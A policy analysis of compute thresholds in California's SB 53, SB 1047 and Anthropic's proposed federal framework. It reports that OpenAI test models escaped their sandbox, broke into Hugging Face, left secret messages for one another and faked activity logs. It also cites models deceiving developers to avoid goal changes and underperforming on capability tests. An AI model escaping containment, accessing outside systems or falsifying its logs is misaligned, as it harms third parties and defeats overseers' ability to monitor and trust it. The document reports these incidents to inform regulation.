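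Compute does less well on the last consideration than one might expect, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish it, even in the transparency report, which must list a model's languages. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing, while SB 53 applies only to developers, as the think tank CSIS points out in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Outsiders therefore have to estimate training compute. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that it puts at 10^26 operations could easily have taken 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. Adding training compute to the transparency report would be an easy improvement.

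The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026. The state's register for this review, California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report in August, and none had appeared by early December. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

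If the department recommends a new threshold on the last permitted day and the Legislature passes it in September 2027, it could take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall about tenfold in that time. Training a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would then take about 10^25.

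New York may be able to update its compute threshold faster. In September 2025 the Assembly committee cited the yearly review as a source of flexibility that the RAISE Act lacked. The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services rulemaking authority that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. If that authority covers the definition of a frontier model, the department could change the threshold without waiting for the legislature, but the three states' definitions would no longer match.

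## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an incident California's law did not reach

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its models were responsible.

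California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. One of its deputy directors, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Snow was more likely referring to how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it than to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

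### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and most of the definition applies only after harm has occurred. It covers harm from a catastrophe, as well as loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The intrusion was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but no account of it mentions an injury, or damage anywhere near the law's $1 billion figure.

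The definition has one more category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the missing report partly to this exclusion, since OpenAI was running a safety evaluation at the time. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to meashow well the models could hack. The research nonprofit METR later found that the models' agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator could therefore have argued that the deception category applied. OpenAI could have replied that faked logs in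 a hacking test don't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law's wording does not clearly settle the dispute.

The 10^26 threshold is a separate condition. Each of these categories concerns frontier models or catastrophes involving them, so a model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law whatever it does. State officials didn't cite the threshold as their reason. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which concerns the type of incident rather than the size of the model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local understood her to mean levels of threat, but she could also have meant training compute.

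One way to separate the explanations is to change one part of the law at a time.

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report the intrusion? |
|---|---|
| Remove the 10^26 threshold | Only if the faked logs met the test for deception |
| Remove the exclusion for evaluations | Only if the faked logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the models were above 10^26 |
| Add break-ins at other companies to the list of incidents | Yes, if the models were above 10^26 |
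| Add break-ins and remove the 10^26 threshold | Yes |

Removing the compute threshold would probably have changed nothing by itself. SB 53's incident reports are like the second stage in the earlier two-stage example. A lower threshold would extend the reporting requirement to more models, but the reports would usually still omit a break-in that injures nobody.

The list of harms also explains why the law did not reach other cases that became public that summer. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these either. The compute threshold is unlikely to be the reason, since every model involved would have had to fall below 10^26 operations, whereas a law that applies only after deaths, injuries or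 a catastrophe would miss all of these cases.

### What is known about the models' training compute

OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Bloomberg reported that there were three models. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train any of them, and no public estimate had appeared by early December.

OpenAI had probably crossed the threshold with an earlier model. In the month after Newsom signed SB 53, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But SB 53 counts operations for each model separately, so one very large model doesn't make a company's other models frontier models. The models in this incident may, like GPT-5, have taken less compute to train than their predecessors, and it is possible that only some of them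 exceeded the threshold.

The compute threshold would have mattered less under an earlier version of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of foundation models below the threshold among the changes legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report California published in November, attributes the law's failure to cover the intrusion to the compute threshold. That can be correct only if the models took 10^26 operations or fewer to train, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Even then, the threshold would be only part of the explanation, because the intrusion would still have fallen outside the law's list of harms.

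If the models were below the American threshold of 10^26, the intrusion is the best example so far of that threshold missing models it should cover. Hooker's small models and DeepSeek's V3 only matched other models that were probably below 10^26 themselves. Here, two or three of the most capable models in existence would have broken into another company without counting as frontier models under California's law. If they were above the threshold, it covered the right models, but the rest of the law did not reach what they did.

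Some of the proposed alternatives to compute thresholds might not have covered the model either. It had not been released and had no customers, so a law based on the number of users would not have covered it. A law that required capability tests before release might not have applied yet, and OpenAI was running a capability test when the intrusion happened. A compute threshold can apply from the start of training, which is one of the advantages that Heim and Koessler claimed for it.

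The incidents also came from companies that spend heavily on compute, as defenders of thresholds would predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders know only about incidents somebody disclosed or a reporter uncovered. When KQED wrote about the intrusion in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and KQED pointed out that the others' silence didn't mean nothing had happened.

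### What a report would have added

In this case, a legal duty to report might have produced less information than OpenAI volunteered. SB 53 allows 15 days for most reports, and OpenAI made its announcement within days of connecting the attack to its own testing. A report would have gone to the emergency office rather than the public, and SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

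A duty to report would have been more useful before the announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity two months earlier, in May. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards, but only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said this left open what OpenAI had known and when.

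California adopted SB 53 largely to collect information. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that timely reports are essential so that authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks". *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out the law, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For that purpose, a definition that is mostly met only after people are hurt brings in evidence too late.

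SB 53 does require large frontier developers to send the emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including unreleased ones. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had warned the state about anything like this. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

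### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

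As reported, the request did not seek to change the compute threshold. This is modest evidence that the models involved in July were above it. OpenAI knows how much compute it uses, and if GPT-5.6 Sol and the pre-release model weren't frontier models, the amendment would not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Still, a company might propose a rule that would not cover its own case, and OpenAI had reasons to appear cooperative.

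Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, was more suspicious. He said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs would fall on smaller developers and could create a "moat" around companies such as OpenAI, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said its new security work had caused great cost and delay.

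Kimura's worry depends heavily on the threshold, which OpenAI didn't propose to change. The new monitoring requirements would affect a small company only if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but they would affect many small companies if legislators lowered the threshold. Monitoring every long training run is a much heavier burden than publishing a page of facts about a model.

However, the smaller developers may not stay harmless. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected persistent attacks from open models that were only months behind the closed ones. Even if a law added break-ins to its list of incidents, it could fail to cover the same behaviour a year later in a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

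### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the incident is strong if judged only by the bill's list of reportable events. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so an incident could qualify even if nobody had died. Its examples included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

But the bill used the same figure of 10^26. A state agency could have changed it only from 2027, after the July 2026 intrusion, and ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the original definition would have remained in force until the agency did so. If prices followed the trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a developer would also have needed close to 2 × 10^26 operations by July 2026 to meet the bill's $100 million cost condition. SB 1047 would therefore have covered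 a narrower range of models than SB 53.

Blaming the compute threshold for SB 53's failure to reach the July intrusion undercuts the claim that SB 1047 would have done better. If the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither law would have applied. If they were trained with well over that amount, SB 1047 would probably have required a report and SB 53 did not, because the two laws defined an incident differently.

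It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Its shutdown and audit requirements might have helped. But its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted "training or reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could legally have run the same test if a court found it reasonable. Calvin made the more cautious claim that the state could by now have been working out how to run mandatory audits. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

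### The September order and the lawsuit

Newsom began that update on 18 September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider four ideas:

- placing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having independent bodies verify the safety documents that these companies file
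- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, so that it would cover the recent incidents

The order doesn't mention the compute threshold. Its last item treats the missing report as a problem with the definition of an incident and refers to the companies involved as "large frontier developers", which a company can become only by training a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

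The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law instead. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and that its practices were a public nuisance, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Public nuisance is a flexible standard of the kind that Kaplow described, and it applies to a company regardless of how many operations it used in training. But such a standard has drawbacks, since OpenAI had no precise notice of what the law required and a court will decide the question long after the event.

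### Baseline standards for everyone

Two days after the lawsuit, the governor's office announced the agency's recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They included "baseline standards for all AI developers", which the state would set. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. California would be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

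Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the panel would require reports of critical incidents within 48 hours, a shorter deadline than in SB 1047. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This is also a measure of computing, but it covers a company's current activity rather than the size of one finished model.

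Neither account mentions a new figure to replace 10^26. If the baseline standards apply to all developers, they would need no compute threshold and would cover the university groups that produce most biological models. Whether that is sensible depends on what the standards require. Protecting a model's weights might cost a small laboratory little, but independent testing at every stage could cost more than developing the model.

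The panel probably intends more than one level of duties. It advised that heavy spending on AI research should make a company a large frontier developer regardless of revenue, and it would have little reason to redefine that category if every company had the same duties. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the advice in a comment collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The change would add well-funded start-ups with little revenue to the category. It would have made no difference in July, since OpenAI's revenue was already far above $500 million.

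The baseline would set standards for all developers, which would address Newsom's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. In other respects he has moved towards the bill he rejected. He had objected to strict requirements that ignored where a system was used, yet the new shutdown powers and audits would apply to frontier developers however their customers use the models. He can fairly say that the evidence has changed, since no AI system was publicly known to have broken into another company when he wrote his veto message. But the break-ins that changed the debate involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, not the small specialised models he had warned about.

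The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

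## The 2026 dispute over lowering the federal line to 10^25

No U.S. federal law sets a compute threshold for AI models, and the House draft that would create one uses California's figure of 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a federal line of 10^25, ten times lower. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, objects that this line would eventually reach start-ups. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says most of the models his company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

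### Who Anthropic's proposal would cover

Anthropic (2026) published the proposal as its *Advanced AI Framework*. To count as a "covered developer", a company must develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test would fill a gap in California's law by covering a well-funded company that has little revenue but spends enough on research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had suggested research spending as a trigger for regulation, though as an alternative to judging models by their own characteristics.

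Anthropic says the scope reflects its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It gives no calculation or test results to show that danger begins near 10^25. Biden's officials claimed less for 10^26, which they set just above the largest model they knew of. Anthropic also concedes that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

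Compared with California's law, the proposal would cover more models from large companies and fewer from small ones.

| Developer and model | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, 10^25 to 10^26 operations | No duties for that model | Full duties |
| Large developer, above 10^26 | Heavier duties | Full duties |
| Small developer, 10^25 to 10^26 | No duties | No duties |
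| Small developer, above 10^26 | Lighter duties | No duties |

Anthropic defines a covered developer but not a covered model. A company that meets both conditions may also sell much smaller models, including some distilled from its best one, and it is unclear from the text whether the duties extend to those.

### What the duties would be

Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a safety framework, certify every year that they had followed it, and publish a risk report every six months. They would also have to document any new model that was materially more capable than their earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

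Within six months of the law passing, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, then publish a review. Developers would also need a security programme that could withstand thieves and disloyal employees. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

This is considerably more work than SB 53 requires, so covering a harmless model would burden its developer more. Anthropic's proposal does have a second stage, in which an outsider examines the models and a government agency could act on a finding of significant catastrophic risk. But a reassuring review would not end the developer's duties, because the proposal includes nothing like the EU's rebuttal procedure.

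A lower threshold would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion either. Anthropic wrote its definition of a critical safety incident a month before the intrusion and took most of it from California's, including the wording that left the duty to report unclear.

### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

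The draft made it difficult for the government to stop a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No publicly disclosed AI incident has met that test, according to *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (Huxiu, 2026).

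Safety advocates were angry about this, and about a provision that let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. He objected to how the law would treat the models it covered, whereas Sacks attacked the choice of models.

Hashim also reports that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it did, and Congress adopted the framework's definition of a covered developer, a small company with a model above 10^26 would lose even the light duties it has under SB 53. Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part of the bill. But Cimino still favours common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, and these two duties are much of what state law now requires of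 small frontier developers.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks responded the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

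David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said the proposed line was about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 operations. The law would therefore reach developers of less capable systems. He argued that the cost would hurt smaller firms most, while rich laboratories could absorb it and gain an advantage.

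By Clark's method, a run of 10^27 operations would have cost about $1 billion at 2024 prices and a run of 10^25 about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. If the law had only a compute condition, Sacks would be right that it covered companies far behind the leaders, and the forecast by Kumar and Manning of at least 103 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 would support him.

### Whether the size condition protects start-ups

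For now, the size condition limits the framework to a small group of very rich companies. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties under it, however large its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Huxiu names the same five. Both lists may be slightly short, since Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models and have enormous research budgets.

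Companies that meet the spending test can generally afford to train a model above either line, 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Suppose a company spends exactly $1 billion on AI research, half of it on computing. If it puts a tenth of its computing budget into the final training run, as OpenAI did in 2024, it has $50 million for that run, which would buy about 10^26 operations at late-2026 prices. The lower line would therefore mainly add models that such a company chose to train with less computing.

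Sacks has a better case on the revenue test. A company might bring in $500 million a year from a popular AI writing tool and train a modest model to run it. A training run of 10^25 operations would now cost about $5 million, or 1% of its revenue, while a run of 10^26 would cost about 10%. Many large businesses of this kind, which wouldn't be at the frontier, might train a model above the lower line and have no reason to go near the higher one.

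More companies will meet both conditions as the industry grows. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation, but successful AI companies grow much faster than prices. A start-up that earns $50 million this year and doubles its revenue annually will earn $800 million in four years. With inflation at 3%, the revenue threshold would be about $563 million by then. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a 10^25 run would by that time cost around $1.4 million. The compute condition would then exclude hardly any company that trained its own general-purpose model, and only the size condition would limit the law's reach.

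"Most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration on the plainest reading of the text, because most software companies don't train large models and don't earn $500 million from AI. Two gaps in the drafting could bring the prediction closer to the truth:

- Anthropic doesn't define AI-derived revenue. If a company adds an AI assistant to accounting software that already earns $2 billion a year, the law might count all of that revenue, or only what customers pay for the assistant.
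- Anthropic also doesn't say whose training counts when one company builds on another's model. The largest Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If Meta's operations count towards the total of anyone who fine-tunes the model, a few hours of fine-tuning would be enough to meet the compute condition.

A broad reading of both would cover many established software companies that have never trained a large model. Congress could prevent that by adding two definitions, without changing the number.

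The framework would also have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. It is less clear whether the agency could change the criteria, since Anthropic mentions rulemaking mainly as a way to keep guidance current.

Sacks has a stronger argument that the duties would favor rich laboratories, though the advantage would be over other covered companies. If the duties cost every covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.04% for one that earned $50 billion. Huxiu makes the same argument about later entrants, which would need a safety team, outside evaluators and a reporting system as soon as they crossed the line. Phasing in the duties as revenue rises would reduce this problem, but the framework describes a single level.

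### Protection for smaller models

The opposite view of who gains from a compute threshold came up in an exchange in June 2026, the month Anthropic published its framework. Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised rules based on FLOP, and Yo Shavit, who has worked on policy there, defended them as protection for smaller models. The exchange included a link to the Transformer article that called compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

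Shavit and Sacks can both be right, because a line at 10^25 exempts small developers that a law on every model would cover, but raises some companies' costs compared with no new law.

Sacks would prefer something close to no new law. In September he said that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under product liability, a court decides after the harm whether the company must pay, so the law needs no compute threshold. This works for harms a company can afford to compensate, but less well for the catastrophes in Anthropic's framework, which could bankrupt the developer long before it had paid all the victims. Under the leaked bill, a company could release a model unless a court stopped it, so the bill was not an approval system.

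Shavit's defence also assumes that small models are less dangerous than large ones, which was fairly safe to assume when the best models were the ones trained with the most compute. If a laboratory can now advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, a high threshold also exempts some of the models that lawmakers most want to examine.

### What McCandlish disclosed

McCandlish said in December 2026 that this had already happened. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of those models advanced the frontier. He also referred to Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of SB 53, in which the company praised the bill for focusing on "large companies developing the most powerful AI systems".

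If McCandlish is right, California's definition of a frontier model now excludes some models that were at the frontier when they came out. The models he describes led the field in some respect, so they are stronger evidence than DeepSeek-V3 that the American line misses models it was meant to cover. His account is also first-hand, since he speaks for a company that knows how much compute it used, whereas most figures for closed models are outside estimates.

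But McCandlish gave no figure for any individual model. "Most" could include small models that nobody would expect to reach 10^26, while the important claim is about the models that advanced the frontier. If those took 9 × 10^25 operations, a line slightly below 10^26 would cover them. If they took 2 × 10^25, a line halfway between the two proposals would still miss them.

He didn't explain how he counted either, and the method could easily determine which side of the line a model falls on. Suppose a model took 7 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. California counts both, so the model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but a company that counted only the original run would put the model below the threshold. A model distilled from a much larger one could also have a small total of its own. Outsiders' estimates are too rough to show which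 side a model is on.

Anthropic has an interest in the claim, which supports the line it is asking Congress to adopt. A lower line would add duties for Anthropic's own models, which makes the claim somewhat more credible than if the line burdened only competitors. But Anthropic already publishes much of what the law would require, so it would have less to change than a rival that doesn't. Huxiu argues that the company's existing safety procedures could also give it an advantage in bidding for government contracts. Publishing the totals and the counting method would answer most of these doubts.

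### Whether any single number could satisfy both sides

McCandlish's account and Sacks's figure of 10^27 could both be accurate, because leading companies may train some models with around 10^27 operations and others with fewer than 10^26. No public estimate confirms the higher figure, which is about twice the largest training run known in July. If both men are right, some leading models used about a hundred times as much compute as the proposed line, and others less than ten times as much.

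Moving the threshold could resolve either complaint on its own. Raising it to several times 10^26 would exclude nearly all the companies Sacks worries about, and lowering it to 10^25 would probably include the Claude models that McCandlish described. A single threshold could satisfy both only if every model lawmakers want to examine took more compute to train than every model they want to leave alone. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 are exceptions to that pattern, since each performed at least about as well as a model trained with several times as much compute.

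Adjusting the number doesn't help, as a hypothetical case shows. Two large laboratories each have a leading model, one trained with 10^27 operations and the other, using better methods, with 6 × 10^25. A start-up has also used 6 × 10^25 operations, but its model is much weaker. Any threshold low enough to cover both leading models would also cover the start-up's.

| Rule | Laboratory's model, 10^27 | Laboratory's model, 6 × 10^25 | Start-up's model, 6 × 10^25 |
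|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Exempt |
| Above 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Above 10^25, large developers only | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

No compute line can separate the last two models, because their totals are identical. The final rule separates them by looking at the companies.

Neither side relies on compute alone. Anthropic adds a condition on company size and expects that it may eventually need a test of capabilities. Sacks would also select by company, limiting the bill to "true frontier companies", but he hasn't explained how to identify them. For small start-ups, the two positions are closer than the argument over 10^25 suggests. They differ when a start-up becomes a large company but its model is still nowhere near the frontier. Anthropic's framework would impose the full duties on that company,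 and an agency that raised the compute line to exempt it could also exempt an efficient model from a leading laboratory.

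## Proposed replacements: capability tests, moving thresholds and company-based triggers

Even if training compute is a poor proxy for danger, a law on frontier AI needs some test of which developers it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that any useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) criticises compute thresholds at length but concedes that nobody has yet found a model property that works better as a proxy.

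Some critics would regulate large AI companies instead of particular models. Others would test what models can do, adjust the compute threshold over time, or regulate how people use AI. Like a fixed compute threshold, any of these replacements could measure something other than danger, miss dangerous models, catch harmless ones or go out of date.

### Testing what a model can do

On 2 June 2026, President Trump created a capability-based system in the United States with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The system is voluntary and concerns only cyberattacks. The order directed several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part are supposed to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release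 it to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

This system avoids the complaint that compute measures the wrong thing, because whether a model qualifies would depend on abilities such as hacking, not on how much compute its training used.

But most developers can't find out what the test is. The White House finalised its framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers. Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published test. However, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies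 had read the rules, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Venture capitalists accused compute thresholds of favouring established firms, but those thresholds are public, so a start-up can look them up.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, because they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

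The system may miss dangerous models too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan who said it would not apply to open-weight models. If they are right, the plan would exempt GLM-5.3, the open model that turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. This is a fault of the policy, since capability testing does not require the exemption.

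### Why a test can't settle coverage before training

A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Testing during training helps only partly, because a model's abilities are hardest to judge while they are still changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, are likely to arise during training, when a law based on test results might not yet apply.

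A developer can try to predict the results of capability tests. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, written for developers whose models are behind the frontier, calls for testing their best models during development and again before deployment. It sets capability limits deliberately low and applies stricter measures to any model that exceeds them. Developers would fit scaling laws to forecast how much training compute a model would need to reach a limit, so capability thresholds used this way still rely on compute for advance notice.

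A capability test's result also depends on how the tester runs the model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics competition when it answered each question once and 86.7% with repeated attempts. A law covering every model that scored above 80% would therefore have applied to R1-Zero only if the test allowed repeated attempts. A legislature would have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools available, and users might later find a setup that works better than the official one.

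A capability test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Heim and Koessler warned that developers might cheat, but a model might also underperform without its developer's help. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute how well these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents faked parts of their logs during a test of their hacking ability, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

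Capability thresholds also give companies a reason not to look for danger. If a company takes on expensive duties only once it finds that its model can help make a weapon, it saves money by never running the test. A compute threshold doesn't have this problem, because counting training operations doesn't reveal whether a model is dangerous. A legislature could make the tests compulsory, but it would then need another rule to decide who must run them. With thousands of models released each year, that rule would have to cost less to apply than the tests.

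Capability tests may still be useful as a second stage. But even for that purpose, Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned that they were not on track to fill the role governments and companies expected.

### Using a benchmark index

A regulator could avoid some of the expense by using scores that already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a single scale of general ability built from nearly 40 benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government use an index of this kind to set the minimum share of computing that companies must devote to safety research, adjusting it as measured capabilities change. The proposed index would include some private benchmarks, so that developers can't easily train for them, and outside organisations could run the tests.

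An index would handle several of the cases where training compute works worst as a measure. DeepSeek-V3 would rank above Llama 3.1 despite using less than a tenth as much compute, and GPT-5 would probably rank above GPT-4.5.

But general ability is still a proxy for danger. In its framework, METR calls simple benchmarks only an approximate guide to risky capabilities, and a protein model such as RoseTTAFold can't take most of the tests in a general index. Epoch also gives priority to leading models, so it covers smaller ones less completely. Compute thresholds are most likely to miss these smaller models, and a regulator that adopted the index would have to pay for many more tests to cover them.

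The index's independence would also matter if its scores decided which companies had legal duties. Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently, though it acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for the underlying research. Such support is normal for a research tool, but other developers could reasonably object that a competitor had helped to design the measure.

A fixed test score would cover more models every year, just as a fixed number of operations does. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch's index, so if only one model reached a score in January, an open model would typically reach it by May. Whether this is over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose. If the score marks an ability that is dangerous in itself, the law should cover every model that has it. If legislators want to watch only the few most advanced models, they have to keep raising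 the score.

### Keeping a fixed distance from the largest run

Legislators who want to cover only the most advanced models could have the compute threshold change over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as meant to rise so that it affects only a small number of systems. California's figure won't rise unless the Legislature changes it. Hooker wants a threshold that changes every year and combines several measures, and Cohere also recommends dynamic thresholds over static ones.

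The simplest moving threshold is a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far, which Kumar and Manning call a "frontier-connected" threshold. In their median forecast, a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. With fixed thresholds, they expect the number of new models captured to grow each year. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are a total of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26.

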